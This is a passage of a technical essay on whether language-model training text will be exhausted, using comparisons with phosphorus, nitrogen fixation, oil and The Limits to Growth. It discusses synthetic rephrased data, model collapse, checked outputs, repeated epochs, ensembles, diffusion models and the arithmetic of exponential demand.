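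Crops need phosphorus as well as nitrogen, and Jasinski states that nothing can replace it in agriculture. Nothing can replace nitrogen either, but Haber found a way to use the almost unlimited supply in the air. The air contains no comparable supply of phosphorus, and because phosphorus is an element, no chemical process can make it from something else. Farmers therefore still depend on phosphate rock. There is plenty of rock for now, even if one doubts the upward revision of Morocco's reserves, but if a shortage came, chemists could not do for phosphorus what they did for nitrogen.

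Where substitution worked, people could say exactly what they needed the material to do, whether that was giving light, lowering a melting point or supplying fixed nitrogen. They could test a replacement by burning it, analysing it or weighing the harvest, and they had an abundant input to make it from, such as petroleum or air. Phosphorus meets the first two conditions but has no substitute because there is no abundant input to make one from.

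Human text does moderately well on the first two. Developers want text that improves a model's predictions, which they can measure precisely as loss, and its usefulness, which they can measure roughly. They can test a substitute by training one model with it and another without it, but such tests are affordable mainly for small models, and what helps a small model may not help a large one.

The input for synthetic text is harder to judge. Models can write trillions of tokens using only existing text and computing power. If computing power can supply whatever models learn from human text, it can replace that text much as air replaced mined nitrate as a source of nitrogen. But some of what models learn from human text may have to come from people or from the world they write about, and more computing power would not produce it.

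### Rewritten pages and model-written textbooks

The most common kind of synthetic text for pretraining is a human-written page that a model has rephrased. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared rephrased pages with ordinary web text and with textbooks written entirely by a model. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced both kinds of synthetic text. It rephrased web pages either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. It wrote the textbooks from only keywords or outlines drawn from web pages, supplying the content itself.

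Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary pages. But with one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

Models trained only on the textbooks had notably higher loss, especially with small amounts of data. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but its advantage seemed to shrink as models grew, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks never caught up. The textbooks likely did worse because a rephrased page keeps the facts and variety of the human original, while a textbook generated from a keyword contains only what the model generating it had already learned.

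Some of the fivefold to tenfold gain may come from cleaning that a good filter would also have done, because Kang and colleagues compared rephrased text with unfiltered web pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generating over a trillion tokens and testing them against curated web text. Pages rewritten as tables, maths problems, lists of common questions or tutorials consistently beat the curated text. Changing the form of a page seems to help even when the page was already good.

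Using a larger model to rewrite training text stopped helping above a certain size. Kang and colleagues had models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the results. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from the smallest model, but text from the largest was no better than text from the middle one, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. This suggests that the gain comes from the new form of the text and not from added knowledge. The largest model probably knows more than the smaller ones, so if knowledge were the main source of the gain, its text should have been the best.

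The evidence is thinner for large models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares paraphrasing a text with training on it repeatedly. Paraphrasing worked better for models of up to 600 million parameters when text was very scarce. The paper's fitted formula predicts that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters and above when developers have at least four times the text that the Chinchilla ratio calls for. Developers of large models are acting as if this extrapolation were wrong. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training collection for which the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Those 8 trillion tokens are more than half the total Meta used for Llama 3. Generating so much synthetic text shows confidence in the method, but it isn't evidence of how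 the model would have done without it.

### Model collapse

Critics of synthetic text object that a model trained on human writing can only reproduce what was in its training data, with mistakes added. The best-known version of this concern is model collapse, the decline that can occur when models are trained on earlier models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before it. Quality fell with each generation, and the later models produced less varied text and more nonsense. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

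A simple example shows why variety disappears. Suppose that someone measures the heights of n people, fits a bell curve to them, draws n new heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and keeps going. Any sample tends to miss the rarest cases, so the usual way of fitting makes each curve slightly too narrow. If the true variance (a measure of spread) is σ², the expected variance after m rounds is

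σ²(1 − 1/n)^m

With 100 people in each sample, half the variance is gone after about 69 rounds, and very tall and very short people disappear first. In text, the equivalent would be rare words, unusual opinions and obscure facts. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides limited samples: a model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and training may not find the best version the model could represent.

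In this example each generation throws away everything that came before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that developers don't work like this, since they keep their old data and add to it. A second example shows how much difference that makes. Each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, and the next generation's batch scatters randomly around that estimate. Call the error variance that one batch contributes v. If every generation uses only the newest batch, the errors add up:

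total after m generations = v × m

If every generation pools all the batches so far, the newest one counts for only 1/m of the data. It moves the estimate by 1/m as much, which adds v/m² to the variance:

total after m generations = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²)

This sum never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is 10v if developers replace their data and about 1.55v if they keep it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for linear regression, a standard way to fit a line to data, and found similar behaviour in small language models.

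Newer work mostly supports them, with conditions. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), discarding earlier synthetic text and training only on the latest batch reduced the recovery ratio, a measure of how far synthetic text makes up for missing human text, by 22%. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that keeping old data is not always enough, because the guarantee depends on mathematical assumptions that some models don't meet. The share of real data, the quality of the first model and the growth of the dataset also matter.

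Kang and colleagues tested an even stronger claim, that as little as 1% synthetic text could cause collapse. Earlier researchers had found this in a model of 124 million parameters trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rephrased text, but mixtures containing model-written textbooks did show the pattern the theory predicts. They trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so their result doesn't show what happens after many generations.

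Developers who keep their human text and filter what they add can therefore probably avoid collapse, but that is a low standard for a substitute. In the averaging example, ten generations of synthetic data leave the error at 1.55v, compared with v from the first batch of real data alone. Keeping the old data limited the harm, but the synthetic batches never improved the estimate.

### Energy return as a test

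Energy return on energy invested is the energy a fuel delivers divided by the energy spent producing it. A synthetic fuel with a return below 1 can't be a source of energy, because making it uses more than it supplies. Ammonia can be burned as fuel, but by Smith and colleagues' figures the best plants get a return of only about 0.6 to 0.7. Smith and colleagues propose it as a way to store renewable power, where some loss is acceptable. Ammonia is still well worth making as fertiliser, because farmers buy it for its nitrogen.

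The most obvious requirement for synthetic text is computation. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter of the model that writes it, and reading the source page takes about as many again. Training takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites a third of the text used to train a 1-billion-parameter model, the total computation per training token rises to about 2.6 times what it would be without rewriting. With the speed-up that Kang and colleagues measured, the whole run would still need only a quarter to a half of the original computation. If the model being trained had 70 billion parameters, rewriting would add only about 2% to the computation, but the benefit may have disappeared at that size, if *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* is right.

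So synthetic text can pass the test when computation is the thing that counts. It does worse when the thing that counts is information about the world. A theorem called the data processing inequality covers this case. If W is the world, T the human text about it, and S the text that a model writes after learning only from T, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. However much the model writes, S can't contain more about the world than T did. A model that has read nothing about a village can write a hundred histories of it, and none of them will tell a reader what happened there.

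This argument is strong, but it proves less than critics sometimes suppose, because the theorem treats information as equally available however hard it is to extract. In that sense, a mathematical proof adds nothing to its axioms, yet people still find proofs useful. Rephrasing can similarly make facts easier for a model to learn, and a model that works through the consequences of its training text may produce something that no single author wrote down. Synthetic text can therefore help models make better use of human text, but it can't add information about the world beyond what the human text contains. New information has to come from outside, as the air and fuel did for Bosch's factory.

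### Answers that something else can check

A developer can create new training data by having a model propose many answers, testing them with a separate program, and training the model on those that pass. Suppose 20% of the model's answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept 200 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 96% of the new training data would be correct, compared with 20% of the original attempts. This improvement comes entirely from the checker. If the model graded its own work and made the same mistakes again, the accepted answers would contain those mistakes.

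In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its model R1-Zero that a pretrained model can improve without human-written solutions to imitate. The developers gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program compared its mathematical results with the known answers and ran its code against tests, and the model received rewards for correct results. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to over 70%. But the starting model had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so this shows how to improve a model after pretraining, not how to do without the text used in pretraining.

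Checked synthetic data can also be better for training than human-written data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines when outside checks make a model's own output useful for training. It cites experiments in which a checked selection of synthetic data clearly beat unchecked data, and in some settings beat the full human-written dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a different method, in which a generator writes new questions aimed at the current model's weaknesses, a strong outside labeller supplies the answers, and each new model trains on everything collected so far.

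A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information per attempt, far less than a page of human writing, so a developer needs a great many attempts. Checks also cover only what someone built them to cover, so code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a case that nobody thought to test.

### Images and video

Cameras record the world directly, so pictures contain information that no one has written down. If models could learn from pictures what they now learn from text, developers would have a very large new supply of training data.

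Models can learn from text and visual data at once without much harm. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data, including video and captioned images. After further training, the second model was better at answering questions about pictures, and the visual data did not make it worse at language. General data could also substitute for scarce specialist data. Training on 20 billion tokens of picture questions plus general text, video or captioned images gave better answers than training on 100 billion tokens of picture questions alone.

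But the extra data did little for language itself. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares training runs that differed only in whether the model received the visual content. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, were almost the same at every model size. The formula relating text loss to scale also barely changed. Coding and common-sense reasoning improved slightly, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) allows for a slightly larger benefit. Its estimates suggest that adding images increases the computation needed to reach the same text loss, but by less than the computation used on the images themselves, so the model may be learning something about language from them.

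Pictures give models new abilities, which may matter more to users than a slightly lower loss on text. But so far they only supplement text and do not yet make up for a shortage of it.

### Where the outside input is missing

How far synthetic text can replace human text depends on the subject. In mathematics, proof checkers reject any argument with an invalid step, though a person still has to check that the statement proved is the intended one. In programming, tests can check code. Proof checkers and tests run quickly on ordinary computers, so developers can expand the supply of synthetic proofs and code about as fast as they can pay for computation, which makes these the closest parallel in text to synthetic nitrogen fertilizer.

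In chemistry, biology and engineering, the outside input is an experiment. An experiment can give a model information that no human has written down, so it may be more valuable than another web page. But cells take time to grow and laboratories cost money, so results arrive much more slowly than tokens.

Much other writing can be checked only by people. Users choose between two answers, correct a mistake, or keep one draft and delete four, and each choice adds a little information about what people want. That information makes model output that a person has selected or edited better training material than raw output, including when it appears on the open web. Human choices are still a weaker check than a proof checker, because people often prefer answers that sound confident or agree with them, and they can't reliably judge claims about things they don't know.

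Even selection by a careful reader is not enough to replace a report of last week's council meeting, a patient's account of an illness or a memoir. Such writing is valuable because it comes from someone who was there. A model can tidy it, translate it or turn it into questions and answers, but only if it first has the witness's account or a recording.

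## Use without depletion: reading the same text again

Once a witness has written down an account, any number of developers can train a model on it. Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. Most goods are rival, including a barrel of oil, a loaf of bread and an hour of a surgeon's time. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, count data as non-rival because many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at the same time. Their standard example is data used in a machine learning algorithm.

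Ten developers that each want to train on ten trillion tokens can all use the same ten trillion, and use them again for next year's models, whereas ten power stations that each burn a million barrels of oil a year need ten million barrels a year between them. Training therefore has no counterpart to the falling side of Hubbert's curve.

A non-rival good can still be hard to get. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard data for fear that a competitor would use it to displace them. They consider this inefficient, since a second user would leave the first with no less data.

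### What another pass is worth

The gain from training on the same text shrinks with repetition. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset, and most early large language models trained for only one, so developers had little evidence on how a second or a tenth pass compares with new text. To find out, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to about 9 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). In one comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion tokens once, and another of the same size was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher, although it had a quarter of the text.

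To turn such results into a formula, they assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. With U for the number of unique tokens, all the passes together are worth

U × (1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …)

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced this sum with a smooth approximation:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ is the effective data, the amount of new text that would give the same loss in a single pass. R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of epochs. R* equals (1 − δ)/δ and measures how slowly repeated text loses value. The best fit to 182 of the runs gave an R* of 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

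| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token (new text = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.16 |

The effective data never exceeds 16.4 times the unique data, U, however many epochs a developer trains for. Training for a hundred epochs takes a hundred times the compute of one epoch and gives about 16 times the effective data. Villalobos and colleagues allow a multiplier of up to five in their estimate of the stock, and a multiplier of five corresponds to between five and six epochs.

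The ceiling of 16.4 is less exact than it looks. The formula explains about 78% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra passes had clearly made the model worse. They had to exclude those runs because D′ can level off but never fall. Real models trained on the same text for too long overfit, meaning they start to memorise that text and get worse at predicting text they haven't seen.

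### When more passes do harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, dealt with overfitting by counting every repeated token as if it were new and then adding a penalty to the usual loss formula. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P sets the size of the penalty. The last term grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model has more room to memorise a small text. Even this version fitted better than the 2023 formula, including on Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs.

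For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the optimum is 950 million parameters and seven epochs under the 2023 formula, but 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under a more detailed version of the penalty formula. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one, chosen with their formula, predicted unseen text clearly better. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for each token) was 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller model.

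Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly measured the value of repeated text by finding how much new text would have given the same loss in one pass. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs in runs totaling 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and after about ten epochs in runs totaling 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, this takes about 25 epochs.

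Part of that gap probably comes from the training settings. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. The 2023 fit also excluded some of the worst results. I would not assume that 15.39 holds for other ways of training.

The useful number of passes also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the 127-million-parameter model did best after about 15 passes and the 2-billion-parameter model after about four. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of passes over web pages stayed at around four. The extra loss from repetition closely followed the ratio in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, R·N/U.

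This ratio is fairly encouraging for large models. The 2-billion-parameter model had only half a unique token per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20. Extending Chai and Xiong's trend to 20 unique tokens per parameter gives about 20 epochs before further passes do harm, though that is beyond the range they tested. If developers kept enlarging models while the supply of text stayed the same, the number of useful passes would fall.

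Repetition is riskier for mixture-of-experts models, a design that many recent models use. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, which saves computation. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared them with ordinary models that use the same number of parameters per token. At the smallest size, repetition began to hurt ordinary models at about eight passes and mixture-of-experts models at about four. By 32 passes, the mixture-of-experts models, which usually perform better, were performing worse than the ordinary ones. The damage depended on all the parameters, including those not used for a given token. Each expert also received much the same small share of the text on every pass, which probably made memorising easier.

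Jha and colleagues also tested whether a developer should filter strictly and repeat what is left. One pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over a strictly filtered selection, but the researchers expect a compromise to beat both.

The type of text matters too. In Chai and Xiong's tests, heavy repetition hurt results most for computer code, which is more predictable than prose, while results for books had still not worsened after 16 epochs. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that the best number of repeats depends most on the type of text, then on model size.

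### Getting more from a fixed collection

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get if text is fixed and compute is plentiful. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, more epochs and more parameters both stopped helping, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Larger models did better again once weight decay was raised, to about 30 times the usual strength for the largest. The 1.4-billion-parameter model then did as well as the ordinary method would have with 2.09 times as much text. Lovelace and colleagues later found that weight decay at ten times the usual strength cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

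Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model was trained on the same text but with different random starting weights and a different random order of the text. Averaging helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the ordinary method achieves with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. All these gains are in addition to those from repetition, since the ordinary method already used the best number of epochs.

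Running an ensemble of eight models to answer every question would be expensive, but a developer can train one small model partly on text the ensemble generates. A small model trained this way kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rephrased text adds to the gain from ensembles.

The method needs very large models relative to the amount of text. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, trained on 200 million tokens, come to 35 parameters per token. At that ratio, the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 would require 525 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion at the Chinchilla ratio. Kim and colleagues predict from trend lines that the gain will persist with more text, but they fitted those lines to collections of only 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens.

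Their results on specialist text may be more immediately useful. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single model trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The paper describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of that gain came from training in smaller batches, which had already raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The run on 73 billion tokens didn't use smaller batches.

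Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further, training a model of 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of the model during training, trained later versions partly to imitate earlier ones, and learned how much weight to give each version's predictions. After 960 epochs in total, the combined versions matched a reference method trained on about 12.9 times as much text. An ordinary ensemble had already matched the reference method at about 10 times as much text, so most of the gain came from ensembling and strong regularisation (weight decay and similar methods) rather than the new techniques.

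### Hiding different words each time

An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from those before it, so a second pass over the same text repeats the same prediction tasks. A masked diffusion model is trained with a random share of the tokens hidden and predicts them from the rest, so its tasks change on every pass.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models on up to 100 million unique tokens. The best ordinary model stopped improving after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model was still improving at 500 and had a lower loss. Fitting the 2023 formula gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for ordinary ones. The latter is about double the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues found, another sign that R* depends heavily on the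 experiment.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a smaller but still large advantage. A diffusion model with 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary one with 1.5 billion. In their largest test, a diffusion model and an ordinary model, both with 1.7 billion parameters, read 10 billion tokens of Python code about 150 times, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests. Diffusion models also overfitted eventually, but much later than ordinary models.

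It is less clear that diffusion itself causes the improvement. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models of 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model averaged 46.8% on six tests and the diffusion model 48.1%. But an ordinary model with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of certain internal units at each step, scored 51.3%. The main comparison didn't include a diffusion model with the same dropout, so it doesn't show which kind is better when developers tune both.

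Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried dropout in a different part of the model and found no benefit, but they nearly closed the gap by training ordinary models on the same text in 16 different word orders. Together, the experiments suggest that repeated text stays useful for longer when something about the training changes each time, and that diffusion is one of several ways to do this.

Diffusion also needs a lot of compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of compute at which it overtakes ordinary training, and found that ten times as much unique text raises this threshold about 150-fold. For the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web, the formula gives about 5 × 10³² operations, some 10,000 times what Villalobos and colleagues estimate for a compute-optimal run on the whole effective stock. The formula comes from experiments with about a millionth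 as much text, so the number is very rough, but it suggests that diffusion will help first with small collections, such as clinical records or rare languages.

### How large the experiments were

| Study | Unique text repeated (tokens) | Largest model (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 44 billion in the largest four-epoch comparison | 8.7 billion | four epochs nearly as good as new text |
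| Kim and colleagues | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion, in ensembles of five | equal to 3.75 times the text |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 1.8 billion | equal to 12.9 times the text, against a weaker baseline |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 25 million to 500 million | 2.5 billion | R* of about 500 for diffusion |
| Ni and colleagues | 500 million to 10 billion | 8 billion | diffusion equal to about 3 times the text |

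None of these experiments reached frontier scale. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 340 times the text in Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch run and 1,500 times the Python collection.

Results from larger models give some support for training on the same text a few times. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, trained for 4.25 epochs and kept improving throughout, according to Muennighoff and colleagues, though its developers didn't compare it with a model trained on new text. GPT-3's training covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its web pages less than once. Developers can therefore count on a few repeats with some confidence, but the evidence for the larger gains from ensembles and diffusion comes only from small experiments and extrapolation.

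### Recycled metal and steam-flooded oil

Recycling is the obvious physical comparison, and it has the same mathematics. If users recover a fraction r of a metal each time they scrap the products made from it, a stock of U tonnes provides

U × (1 + r + r² + …) = U/(1 − r)

tonnes of use in total. With half recovered each time, the stock does the work of twice its weight. Muennighoff and colleagues' ceiling of 16.4 corresponds to a recovery rate of about 94%.

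But metal and text lose value for different reasons. Copper that nobody recovers ends up in landfill or scattered in small amounts, where it is of little use. A web page is still complete after a model has trained on it 40 times. That model would learn little from training on it again, but a new model can learn as much from its first pass as the old one did. Copper in a building's wiring also isn't available to anyone else until someone strips it out.

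Enhanced oil recovery is a better comparison for ensembles and stronger weight decay. Producers at Kern River burned fuel to make steam and get more oil from a field they already had. Developers similarly use compute to learn more from text they already have.

Steam, however, could recover only the oil that earlier methods had left behind, whereas a better training method can use the whole collection, including every page that earlier models learned from. Engineers could also estimate how much oil Kern River originally held, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a model could learn from the web. There must be a limit, because no method can extract information that the text doesn't contain. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* defines this limit as the loss that any form of training would approach on a fixed collection with unlimited compute. Researchers can estimate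 it only by extrapolating from the methods they have tried.

### What "exhausted" can mean

An oil field is exhausted when the remaining oil isn't worth extracting. Text is exhausted in roughly the same sense when a given training method can get almost nothing more from it. Using every page once doesn't meet this condition, since a second pass is worth almost as much as new text. A halt in a model's progress doesn't necessarily meet it either, because the model may be too small or training may have ended too soon.

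A collection of text that is exhausted for one method can still be useful to another. Kim and colleagues could gain little more from their 200 million tokens under ordinary settings, yet stronger weight decay alone helped as much as doubling the text. Improvements like this make it risky to forecast exhaustion from present methods. But even with the several safeguards against overfitting that Jha and colleagues tried, repeated text was never fully as good as the same amount of new text.

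## Growth in demand: how much time a larger stock buys

Private archives, better filters, synthetic text and repeated passes over the same text would all increase developers' effective stock of training data. How many years that adds depends on how fast their use of text is growing. At the rate datasets grew up to 2024, a tenfold increase in the stock would add only about two and a half years. A tenfold increase in the stock of oil can add a century, because oil use grows much more slowly.

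### When use keeps growing

Suppose people use an amount C of some resource this year, and their use grows steadily at a rate k. After t years they are using Ce^(kt) a year, and by year T they have used (C/k)(e^(kT) − 1) in total. Setting that total equal to the stock R and solving for T gives

T = (1/k)·ln(kR/C + 1)

The physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, called T the exponential expiration time. In his calculation, use grows at a constant rate until the last unit is gone and then drops to zero. Real oil production doesn't end like that, so the formula is better for comparing cases than for predicting when a resource will run out.

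A resource with 50 years of reserves at the present rate of use, which is close to oil's position today, would last about 37 years if use grew by 1.5% a year. Ten times the reserves would last about 143 years. If use grew by 7% a year, the same two stocks would last 21 and 51 years, so the extra reserves would add 30 years instead of 105.

### The tables in *The Limits to Growth*

The formula became famous through *The Limits to Growth*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, retells a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover its pond in 30 days, which means that half the pond is still clear on day 29.

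For each of 19 resources, the book gives a "static index", which is known reserves divided by yearly use, in years. It also gives an "exponential index", calculated from the formula above with a projected growth rate, first for known reserves and then for five times that amount.

| Resource | Static index (years) | Projected growth in use (% a year) | Exponential index (years) | With five times the reserves (years) |
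|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6 | 95 | 154 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 6.4 | 31 | 55 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 4.1 | 9 | 29 |

Critics have long quoted the exponential index as a list of failed predictions. According to Resilience's *Cassandra’s curse*, the journalist Ronald Bailey wrote in 1989 that the book had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981, mercury by 1985 and petroleum by 1992. Each date is 1972 plus the number of years in the index for known reserves. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, makes the same claim about twelve materials and gives 1990 for oil, apparently counting from 1970. The Conversation traces this reading to a book review in the *New York Times*.

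Donella Meadows (2012), who co-wrote the book, objected in a 1995 column that it "makes no absolute predictions" and contains only "if this, then that" statements. She never said that oil would run out by the 1990s.

Meadows has the stronger argument. The column next to the one the critics quote assumes five times the reserves, and in it oil lasts until about 2020. The book also says that prices, mining technology and substitution will determine how much of a resource is actually available. But it did call the exponential index the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continued, and people understandably read that as a forecast.

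The clearest prediction in *The Limits to Growth* was that if demand kept growing exponentially, most important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, whatever people discovered, invented or recycled. The book supported this with a more detailed simulation of a resource like chromium, in which better mining kept the price low for decades, until costs rose faster than technology could reduce them and buyers switched to other metals. The supply lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20. This simulation did account for markets and prices, though Bailey later complained, in Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, that the book's model basically ignored them.

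### What the tables got wrong

For oil, five times the known reserves turned out to be a good guess. Reason reports that the world produced nearly a trillion barrels between 1972 and 2012 and still had reserves of 1.2 trillion, for a total almost five times the 455 billion barrels the book started from. At the growth rate in the table, even that much oil would have been gone by about 2020.

The oil lasted because demand grew more slowly than projected. Oil use had been rising by about 7% a year before the 1973 embargo, so a projection of 3.9% must have looked moderate. If use had kept growing at 7% from the 12.5 billion barrels of 1966, the world would have needed about 630 billion barrels in 2024, when it actually produced 36 billion. Growth over those 58 years averaged under 2% a year, including the fast years at the start.

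Copper followed the same pattern. Mines have produced so much since 1970 that their output and present reserves together equal about six times the reserves of that year. With growth of 4.6% a year, the world would now be using over 90 million tonnes annually and would have exhausted even the sixfold supply by about 2022. Mines actually produced 23 million tonnes in 2025. (Companies might well have proved more copper if customers had wanted it, so supply and demand aren't independent here.)

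Fertiliser use was doubling every ten years when the book appeared, from a base of 50 million tons in 1970. Reason puts the extrapolated figure for 2012 at 400 million tons and actual use at 150 million. Four doublings by 2010 would have made 800 million tons, so the extrapolation was further off than Reason suggests.

Slower growth in demand was a large part of why old scarcity forecasts failed, though people who cite those failures usually credit discovery and technology.

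### The same calculation for text

A training run needs its whole dataset at once and leaves it intact. The limit comes when a single run would use all the text there is. If the largest dataset now has D tokens and grows by a factor g each year, it will have D·g^T tokens after T years, and it will equal the effective stock S when

T = ln(S/D)/ln(g)

*The Limits to Growth* calculated that even if people recycled every tonne of chromium, demand would exceed the whole supply after 235 years. The formula for text gives the same answer when applied to the book's figures for chromium.

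Villalobos and colleagues took 10 trillion tokens as the typical size of the largest datasets in early 2024. If the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens and datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, the time until they reach the size of the stock, T, is about 3.9 years, which matches the paper's central date of 2028.

| | Growth in use per year | Time with the present stock (years) | Time with ten times the stock (years) | Gain (years) |
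|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, slow growth | 1.5% | 37 | 143 | 105 |
| Oil, fast growth | 7% | 21 | 51 | 30 |
| Text | 140% | 3.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 |

Text would run out at almost the same time if each training run destroyed its dataset. Bartlett's formula would give 3.8 years instead of 3.9, because at this rate of growth each year's use exceeds that of all earlier years combined.

Epoch AI's estimate that non-public text would delay exhaustion by a year and a half fits this formula, which gives that delay for a stock 3.7 times as large. Messages and closed platforms might make the stock four or five times as large, which would delay exhaustion by 1.6 to 1.8 years. At this rate of growth, each order of magnitude delays exhaustion by 2.6 years, so Ferguson and Levin's appeal to orders of magnitude is weaker than it seems.

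How long the stock lasts is just as sensitive to the growth rate. Villalobos and colleagues give a 95% interval of roughly 1.9-fold to 3-fold growth a year. With the stock held fixed, the limit is 5.5 years away at the low end of that range and 3.1 at the high end. If datasets grew by 30% a year, still far faster than oil use ever grew for long, 300 trillion tokens would last 13 years.

Villalobos and colleagues knew that the trend could not last, since simple extrapolation gives datasets of over a quadrillion tokens by 2030. They therefore gave half the weight to a second projection, based on compute, in which growth slows after about 2030 as developers run into limits on chips, electricity and money. Oil forecasters in 1972 could have used a similar projection of slowing growth.

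### Have datasets kept growing?

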